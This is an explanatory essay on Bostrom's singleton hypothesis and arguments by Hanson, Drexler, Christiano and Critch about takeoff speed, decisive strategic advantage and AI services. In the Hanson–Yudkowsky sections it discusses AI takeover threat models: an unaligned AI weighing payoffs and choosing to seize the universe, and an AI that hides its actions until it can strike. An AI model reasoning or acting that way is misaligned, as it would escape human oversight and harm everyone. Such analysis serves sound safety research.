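# Arguments that advanced AI will not produce a single ruling power: Hanson, Drexler, Christiano and Critch

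## What is the singleton hypothesis, and which parts of it do the critics deny?

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually come under one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) and judged it "more likely true than not". The hypothesis is relevant to artificial intelligence because a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human at most mental tasks, could help such an agency form or could itself be the agency.

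Four writers often come up in arguments against the AI version of this forecast: Robin Hanson, an economist; Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology; and Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, both AI safety researchers. They disagree with different parts of it, though Critch hardly disputes it at all. He worries that a world without a ruling power could still destroy humanity.

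### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The United States government has much of that control inside its borders, but it falls well short of being a singleton because it cannot stop other nuclear states from threatening it.

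Whether a power counts as a singleton depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

Many arrangements could count as a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, provided nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom's oddest example has no ruler in the ordinary sense. It is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can check on one another, outsiders are at a disadvantage, so self-interest leads them to join. If the code is detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He also counts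 a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values.

A singleton does not have to be intrusive either. It could contain people and groups with clashing aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do nothing except guarantee security, almost unnoticed. Bostrom's examples can all solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race, in which everyone would gain if all sides held back but no side can safely hold back alone.

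Because the concept is so broad, the prediction that a singleton will arise is more likely to be true but less informative. Someone who accepts it still doesn't know whether to expect a parliament or a tyrant. In debates about AI, most people picture a machine dictator, which is only one kind of singleton, and most of the criticism addresses that kind.

### Bostrom's grounds for expecting one

He begins with history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and now there are regional alliances and international bodies as well. If the trend continues, it ends in one unit. The trend is real, but every past step produced larger units that still had rivals, and the last step would have to remove the rivals altogether. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that this has never happened, and that even in America's "unipolar moment" after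 the Cold War, other states and corporations could still check the US government.

Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI could all make central rule easier. Bostrom concedes that cryptography could make it harder, especially as more of life moves online, at least for singletons that depend on strong central control.

A single agency might also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. It could then use that lead to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. Bostrom supports this argument by citing *Engines of Creation*, an early book on nanotechnology by Drexler, who later became one of the critics.

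The world could also unify by consent. If only a singleton can solve certain problems, and those problems grow more pressing, support for one may build gradually or arrive suddenly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But neither came close to having the two powers in Bostrom's definition, so they are better evidence that disasters create demand for world institutions than that this demand leads to a singleton. Bostrom also allows that if the disadvantages of a singleton outweigh the advantages, "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely.

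Finally, a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. This is more a reason to care about a singleton than to expect one. A world empire that broke up after fifty years would technically satisfy the hypothesis but might change little.

The word "eventually" sets no deadline. Bostrom gives no figures for this, but suppose for illustration that a divided world has a 1% chance of unifying in each century. The chance that it has never unified after *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% after a hundred centuries and under 1% after five hundred. If instead the chance started at 1% and halved every century, perhaps because defences kept improving, the total chance over all future time would be only about 2%. Long periods of division are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. A critic would need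 some reason to think that the chance of unification falls quickly, or that civilisation will end first.

### The benefits and dangers he sees

Bostrom predicts a singleton without recommending one, but he thinks a good one could prevent arms races. It could also prevent a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared, a danger Hanson modelled in 1998. It could block evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes, and it could prevent extreme inequality. A singleton that people set up in advance might share the gains more fairly than one that the winner of a technological race set up afterwards.

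One drawback of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket." When a single state adopts a ruinous system today, other states overtake it, its people leave, and it picks up ideas from better-run places. None of this would correct a bad singleton. Some kinds of singleton would also add layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force, against opponents who still had real power, could itself be a disaster.

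### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of AI often fold the hypothesis into a larger story in which one laboratory's system races ahead, takes over, and rules by its own lights. That story contains three separate claims:

- **(a)** One AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- **(b)** Superintelligence will be a single agent with its own goals.
- **(c)** Power will eventually come together under one agency, by some route.

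Only (c) is Bostrom's hypothesis.

**Decisive strategic advantage**, in claim (a), means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The phrase comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an online reading group on the book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), participants debated whether the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s gave the United States such an advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Their disagreement shows that the threshold is hard to locate even with hindsight. The threshold also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to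 conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

More recent writing has not settled whether AI could give anyone such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder could shut down every rival AI programme by threat or by force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI good enough to overpower today's systems might not overpower a competitor only slightly behind, and that a country that believed it was losing could turn to sabotage or military strikes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely, and calls the technical possibility "deeply uncertain".

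How a project might get so far ahead depends on the **takeoff**, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the mechanism with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI. Later systems do 5%, then 50%, and at 100% AI development no longer needs people. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes a "fast" takeoff as looking like a breakthrough within a small group, and a "slow" one as looking like an acceleration spread over the wider economy or a large firm.

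**Foom** is a very fast takeoff inside one project, driven by an AI improving itself. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, imagines an android called Tóngzhì that works with its makers through repeated redesigns, outgrows its body and approaches superintelligence, but has no wish to rule and lives peacefully alongside everyone else. So foom doesn't guarantee a singleton. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slow takeoff could still produce a winner.

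Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, separate speed from victory with a small model. One AI begins its takeoff, and a second begins its own after a lag *L*. Each takeoff lasts a time *T*. The first AI then needs a time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the second needs a time *D* to put up a defence. The attack lands at *T* + *A* and the defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*, so the leader wins if

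*A* < *L* + *D*.

*T* appears on both sides and cancels. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, the leader wins whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade. If the lag is 2 days and an attack takes 10, the same 3-day defence is ready in time and both survive. The model assumes equal takeoffs, an automatic attack and no bargaining, all of which are open to doubt. Speed would probably still matter too, because a two-month lag leaves the second AI much further behind when progress is very fast. Even so, one has to estimate the lag and the balance between attack and defence, because knowing whether takeoff is fast or slow isn't enough to predict the outcome.

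Claim (b) is about what kind of thing superintelligence would be. If it is a single agent, the outcome depends on its goals, so the debate needs the idea of **intent alignment**. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He used the fuller name, "intent alignment", on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers the AI's motives but not its competence. His example is an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned. Alignment in this sense doesn't determine how many rulers there would be. The world could stay as divided as it is now if every government had a perfectly aligned AI, but if only one government had one, it might end up ruling the rest.

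The opposite of claim (c) is a **multipolar** world, such as the present one, with several independent powers, none of which can rule the others. Some authors count AIs and others count powers, which can cause confusion. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences will shape the future, whereas Bales has governments and corporations in mind. A world government that ran on thousands of separate AI systems would still be a singleton.

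### Why (c) can survive the loss of (a) or (b)

Suppose (a) is false, and ten AI projects stay level with one another permanently. A singleton could still form if their governments created a world authority after a war or a near miss and gave it the means to enforce its decisions, or if a self-enforcing moral code spread.

Suppose instead that (b) is false, and advanced AI is a large collection of tools with no overall goals. A human government with good enough surveillance tools might then rule the world, and the agency at the top would be made up of people.

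The claims do support one another, though. The United States held an atomic monopoly for several years and did not impose a world government. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the post-war plan for control of atomic weapons collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could outvote him. The same article reports Bostrom's view that many of the scruples and fears that keep people from using such an advantage need not apply to a machine. People hesitate to stake all they have on an even chance of doubling it, for instance, and an AI might not. On that view, (a) supplies the means of domination and (b) removes a reason for restraint, so evidence against either should lower one's confidence in (c) somewhat, without refuting it. Defences that stay cheap, encryption that holds, or settlements in space that become independent before anyone has unified the Earth would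 bear on (c) directly.

### Where the four critics stand

Hanson disputes (a). In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that advances would spread among many competitors instead of accumulating in one project. Christiano also disputes (a), and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the heir to Hanson's gradualism. In a comment under Grace's post, however, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would lead to a decisive advantage. Drexler disputes (b). In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treats agents as one kind of product that AI development can produce, and denies that a system of many AI services is equivalent to a single agent pursuing a single goal.

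In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch starts from a multipolar world and describes how competition within it could kill everyone with no single person or machine to blame. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put a 44% probability on a path to extinction that falls between 2030 and 2040, most likely through the gradual automation of industry until the economy can run without people.

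## Would one AI project pull far ahead of everyone else?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected software to eventually become much smarter than people, but they disagreed about whether one small group, or one machine, could get there so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world.

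### Hanson's case that progress is shared

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It plans to improve them over many rounds, keeping the best versions to itself, until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

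The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It had an enormous head start on one of the most powerful inventions of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better than UberTool.

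He also listed factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a technology race finishes. The gap widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, which lets them use what leaks, or if they buy parts from one another, because a winner's suppliers gain too. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information about farming and industry leaked more easily.

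Hanson's 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which he reposted during the debate, argues that futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient colonies, factories and AI projects because they underestimate how much people now depend on one another. A small isolated group does become more capable over time, but a small group that trades also improves and stays far ahead of it.

### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway

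Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he thought this was because Engelbart's tools were too limited. A word processor saves typing but doesn't help with the hard part of inventing something, which happens in the inventor's head. Engelbart's team also got most of its progress from outside. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds it up by only 0.5%.

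An AI that could do the inventing itself would escape both limits. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it finds one, it can install the improvement in itself and start the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total collected grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the investor reinvests it, the interest earns interest too, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. He used these equations to show why past trends might not continue once AI research feeds back into itself, though he did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI.

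Self-improvement runs away only if the feedback is strong enough. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron in a pile sets off. The reaction dies down if *k* is just under 1 and runs away if it is just over 1. Similarly, suppose a 10% improvement in an AI leads to another half as large, and so on. The gains would never total more than 20%. If each were slightly larger than the one before, they would continue until they hit some other limit. Yudkowsky knew of programs that had improved for a while before they stalled, such as Eurisko, an AI system from the 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb. But he thought an AI would either stall like this or take off within weeks or hours, and that a pace comfortable for humans would need an unlikely balance between the two.

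His evidence came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. So the returns to better brain design had not diminished by the time humans evolved. Hanson found the speed the hardest part to believe. Doubling every hour, say, would be far out of line with earlier growth and too fast for any rival team to react. He also had some sympathy for the view of Douglas Lenat, Eurisko's creator, that machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which fits Lenat's view better than the idea of a clever design improving itself from a small start.

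### Does expecting a race create one?

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson also warned that people can describe any big technology as a war that only one side can survive. A country that believes this will stop sharing and devote everything to the race, giving its rivals good reason to do the same. He granted that a group with a sudden breakthrough in ems, his word for computer emulations of particular human brains, could become enormously wealthy. But most economic winners do little harm to anyone else, and he asked why AI would be different.

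Yudkowsky replied that whether one project pulls ahead depends on the technology, which he compared to terrain. If the ground is smooth, nobody pulls away even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is steep, one participant will pull away if the participants keep secrets, but not if they share their work. If there are cliffs, one participant may make a discovery that lets it take over even though everyone had shared their work until then. The expectation of a race can bring one about only on steep ground. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs.

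He then imagined an AI that did not share human values and had just gained a decisive lead. If it shared its technology and traded, it would get 10 units of whatever it valued. If it took over the universe, it would get 1,000, so it would take over. That follows if success is certain. If failure would leave it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1%. If it would lose 1,000 units by failing, the chance has to be above 50.5%. Hanson accepted that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but he doubted that any AI would get so far ahead, which makes the payoffs much less important than the chance of winning.

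In "Singletons Rule OK" Yudkowsky objected to the word "war". He argued that a singleton need not use its power to rule, and that a benevolent one might leave people alone. He was frightened of a future without a singleton, where rivals spend vast resources on defence and nobody can stop a sadist from torturing captive minds. Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose which sort they got. He was more wary of the fight that might be needed to create one, and warned that a project that says its AI will take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if the AI could never do it.

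### What a lead is worth

Much of the dispute is about how long a lead lasts compared with the time AI takes to become twice as capable. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined countries racing to improve ems that already think 10,000 times as fast as a person. One country finds an improvement 50 minutes before the others, which gives each of its ems the equivalent of about 347 days of thinking to look for the next one. He didn't expect this future, but it shows how a close race could become unstable.

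More generally, if two projects grow at the same steady rate, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

The table gives some illustrative values.

| Time for capability to double | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The middle row uses a measured rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length was doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with an older estimate of seven months. At the faster rate, a six-month lead means handling tasks about 3.3 times as long. It doesn't mean 3.3 times the military power, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. A leader that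 could do the same things as a follower, only on tasks 3.3 times as long, might have no decisive advantage, though a factor of 64 would be harder for followers to cope with.

### Christiano's slow takeoff, which is still very fast

Christiano argued the gradualist side in "Takeoff speeds" in 2018, without relying on ems. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling, which requires growth of about 19% a year, would be extraordinary.

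Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the economy and military power. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. By the time anyone could build a runaway system, the world would already have many other strong AIs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

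"Slow" is misleading here. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much. If human output stayed flat, growth in the four years before that would be roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, which nearly doubles the economy. With ordinary growth in human output, the economy fully doubles over those four years, so the case passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet only four years separate a normal economy from one that doubles in a year.

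In a 2021 transcript with Christiano, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage. He accepted that there is always some earlier version, but denied that a machine with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argued that the first self-sustaining nuclear pile had a predecessor an hour earlier that was not quite critical, and that no cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing might sensibly do nothing, but might strike if it could hide everything.

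Yudkowsky's main example was again chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a big jump in those abilities. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy gains as they go. Yudkowsky thought this explained why AI might develop differently but didn't show that it would. I think Christiano's answer is a good reason to give the chimpanzee case less weight, but it doesn't rule out a similar jump from some undiscovered method.

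They also disagreed about how AI would affect the economy. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow institutions would keep early AI from having much effect on output. He expected growth to stay near its normal rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore those obstacles ended the world.

### Could a gradual takeoff still have one winner?

In a post that AI Impacts published in 2019, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument, which he summed up as an industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

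He began with warfare, arguing that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have beaten the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did.

To show how one project might build such a lead, he imagined several projects that can each publish an invention or keep it secret. All of them can use whatever anyone publishes, but only the inventor can use a secret. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most technology, even though the others together invent more. Spies might not close the gap in time. The Soviet Union had agents inside the American atomic bomb project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

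Christiano objected that a company that hoards its technology will fall behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the revenue on developing more. Investors can support the hoarder for a while, as Google's parent company supported DeepMind. But if AI makes the whole economy boom, the backers who could afford a leading project one year may be relatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo conceded the point in the discussion below the post. The hoarder might still know more than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the funding.

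Two ways around the problem came up in the same discussion. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google does with its search engine. A government can tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. His objection is therefore much stronger against a lone company than against a state.

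### What had happened by late 2026

The leading laboratories were close in capability. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that in recent months each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Neither had this ability to itself for long, if at all, which is roughly what Hanson would have predicted. But both kept their strongest models back while selling weaker ones, so a laboratory can sell and hoard at the same time, as Kokotajlo's argument requires.

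The lead has also changed hands. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), compared the companies on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI then led until Anthropic sped up similarly in late 2025 and caught up. nostalgebraist suspects this happened because Anthropic started using the same training method later. If so, an important advance gave its first user only a temporary lead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the leading closed ones.

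None of this rules out one project pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky's 50-minute example began with a close race, and a gap of a few months is within Kokotajlo's range. A lot depends on whether progress is speeding up, and the evidence on that has shifted towards Yudkowsky's view. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models, as they were after pretraining and before any later training, by how badly they predict unseen text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

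gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI, gw argues, had failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep fall was a burst of catching up and need not continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise places an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

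AI does seem to be speeding up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from a METR assessment of Anthropic that the effect is larger and growing faster than he had expected. He now thinks early automation of AI research is much more likely, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely. An explosion depends on whether better AI would keep accelerating its own improvement with a fixed amount of computing power, which is Yudkowsky's question about *k* and was still open.

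Christiano's test was still undecided, because world output was growing far too slowly to double in four years, let alone one. He had expected AI to transform the economy before it became extremely powerful. By late 2026 AI could find new weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but economic growth had shown no comparable change. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast somewhat better, but slow adoption could also explain it, in which case a sudden takeoff need not follow.

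Yudkowsky won his best-known wager with Christiano. He had given more than a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%, that an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. On those odds, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least two, which is useful but limited evidence for a theory of takeoff. Two rival companies also reached gold-medal level at the same contest, which does not look much like one project leaving the others behind.

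Hanson had not changed his mind by 2023. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argued that a takeover by one self-improving system would require several unlikely things to happen together, including a huge improvement that its owners failed to notice.

Some people at AI laboratories have raised concerns similar to his older warning about races. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written in response, includes Anthropic's training curve, which companies rarely publish. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using that curve to set a limit. One drawback is that it leaves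 out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

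## What might a world without a single ruling AI consist of?

If no AI project pulls far ahead, power stays divided, but the resulting world could take many forms. Drexler and Hanson have each described one in detail. Drexler expects a growing supply of AI services that people use for particular jobs. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of ems, the emulated human minds from his debate with Yudkowsky.

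### Drexler's services

In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a service is a task that a system performs for a client. Drexler writes that a typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, produces another text and stops. It might need a deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate superbly, but any effort it spent on other goals would only make it slower and more expensive. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the same example in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, where he says that a superhuman Google Translate would still be a translation app.

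The collection of services as a whole is general because one of the services is developing new ones. If a client needs something that no existing system can do, the development services build a system that can, so no single system has to be able to do everything.

Drexler accepts that AI research could speed up explosively, but he denies that a self-improving agent has to drive the speedup. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Software gradually takes over some of these jobs. When Drexler wrote, programs could already search for better neural network designs, though people still had to choose the range of designs to search. Each new tool helps researchers build the next one sooner. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can also do the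 AI research still left to humans, so all of the research could eventually be automated.

One AI system helps to build another, and developers test the new one before releasing it as a fixed product, so no program has to rewrite itself. Drexler sees little reason for a company with such tools to combine them into one autonomous system, where they would be harder to inspect and replace.

This process can also produce agents. A self-driving car is an agent, since it plans and acts on the road, but it need not learn on its own. A fleet of *N* cars can send its data to a central developer, which gains experience *N* times as fast as one car and spreads the cost of training over all of them. The developer then tests an improved version and sends it to every car. Drexler thus separates learning from performing. People do both together, which may be why it seems natural that a very capable machine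 would keep changing itself. Drexler adds that efficient components of a development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

### What would a rogue agent meet?

Services that can build almost anything could also build a dangerous agent, and Drexler thinks someone probably will build one unless others prevent it. But the technology needed to build it would already have given everyone else very capable services. In Drexler's account, a superintelligent agent therefore appears in a world that has had time to prepare, rather than in a world with nothing comparable, as in the usual story.

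Bostrom defines a "superpower", such as a superhuman talent for hacking or strategy, as an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent could therefore be enormously capable by present standards and still have no superpowers. Drexler argues in a section called "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability" that a well-prepared world "need not be vulnerable to subsequent takeover by superintelligent agents".

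In the preparation he describes, AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences, in simulations that favour the attackers. Defenders would then install the security systems that had held up, using far more resources than they expected to need. After that, they would watch for dangerous physical capabilities and act to block any threat they found. None of this requires knowing how to give a superintelligent agent the right values.

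Drexler says little about how rival governments would agree to such a system. If it could stop any threat anywhere, it would also come close to being a singleton, since Bostrom's definition includes a machine that guarantees security and does almost nothing else. Several governments might control it jointly, under different bodies of law, but somebody would still have to decide what it enforced.

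### Would integrated agents win anyway?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, raised a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). It is hard to make sure that each service is safe if the services are very powerful, but hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak.

Many tasks are hard to split among separate services. When Ngo wrote his comments on Drexler's ideas, he relied on an overall impression of them that he had built from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding an idea and another for writing an essay would share that impression. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so it might be more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system. A service that coordinated all the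 others over long projects would need broad knowledge and skill at planning, so it might look a lot like the agent that Drexler's model was supposed to make unnecessary.

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that buyers will push in the same direction, since people would rather be driven somewhere than be given good directions. Human supervision also limits speed. If a person takes up half the time spent on each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

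Some of this doesn't apply to Drexler, because Gwern is arguing against AI that only gives information, and Drexler's services can also act. Someone who doesn't want to drive, for example, can buy a driving service. Gwern's other argument is more of a problem for Drexler. An agent can choose what data to learn from and how long to think about it, which should make it more intelligent as well as more useful. Defenders of CAIS can reply that separate services could make those choices, but this raises Ngo's objection again, that they might not do it as well as one integrated system.

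Drexler also doubts that competition will force people to hand over their most important decisions. Speed matters much more in a dogfight than in deciding whether to go to war. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer leaders excellent options, and leaders will probably want to keep their authority. This argument is more convincing for a few large decisions than for the thousands of small ones involved in running a company. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out. The company then removes the executive, and the narrow systems become one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

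Even services that stay within their bounds can do harm. Drexler warns that they could help criminals and hostile states, and produce entertainment so appealing that people welcome it while it damages them. Under his model, people would have less need for a machine with its own plans for the world, but they would be no better at choosing what to ask for.

### After large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed how well the report had held up. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this considerably weakened his argument that general agents would be much harder to build than collections of services, and he thought people would probably build such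 agents. But he saw that developers were adapting general models to particular jobs, and he still knew of no good argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than a well-organised group of task-focused ones.

Drexler has kept to the main idea since then. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he points out that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution, which shapes what they expect of AI. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, online by January 2026, synthesizes two years of articles. In it, he writes that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He wants people to direct very capable AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents with their own agendas.

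Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler in *Import AI 441* (2026) with realising before ChatGPT that the first truly powerful AI would be a set of interacting services. That fairly describes how most people first encountered powerful AI, but it fits the models of late 2026 less well. By then, a single general-purpose model could work as an agent and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ngo and Gwern were closer on this point, since developers found it worthwhile to put many abilities into one system and buyers wanted systems that act.

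The largest projects have some features of both pictures. Live Science reported in September 2026, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The job was bounded, as in Drexler's model, but agents did the work. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with different skills, none of them general on its own, that pass tasks to one another. They proposed overseeing such networks through controlled markets, with audits and records of each agent's reputation.

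### Many agents are not many powers

The 10,000 agents all worked for OpenAI, so they were not 10,000 separate powers. The number of powers depends on who can stop the agents or give them different orders. A company with a million agents is one power unless it loses control of them, while two rival companies are two powers even if each has only one agent.

It is harder to count the separate powers when firms rent their AI. If a thousand firms use agents from the same provider, they may compete fiercely, but the provider might be able to cut them all off or change how their agents behave. It can't do that to a firm that has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. If a government can give the provider orders, that government may be the one that ultimately holds power over the provider's customers.

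Drexler's model is therefore a weaker argument against a singleton than it first appears, since one organisation could own all the best services. Drexler acknowledges that if progress becomes very fast and depends on private tools, a wide gap could open between the leader and everyone else, and the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists this possibility among the things he tends to leave out, along with the question of when people would still want agents. If only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, economic power could become concentrated even if every model behaves as a well-bounded service.

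### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* starts from a different technology. In his scenario, engineers build the first AI that can do most human jobs by scanning human brains in fine detail and emulating them. Each emulation, or em, thinks and feels much as the original person did, but its owner can copy it as easily as any other program.

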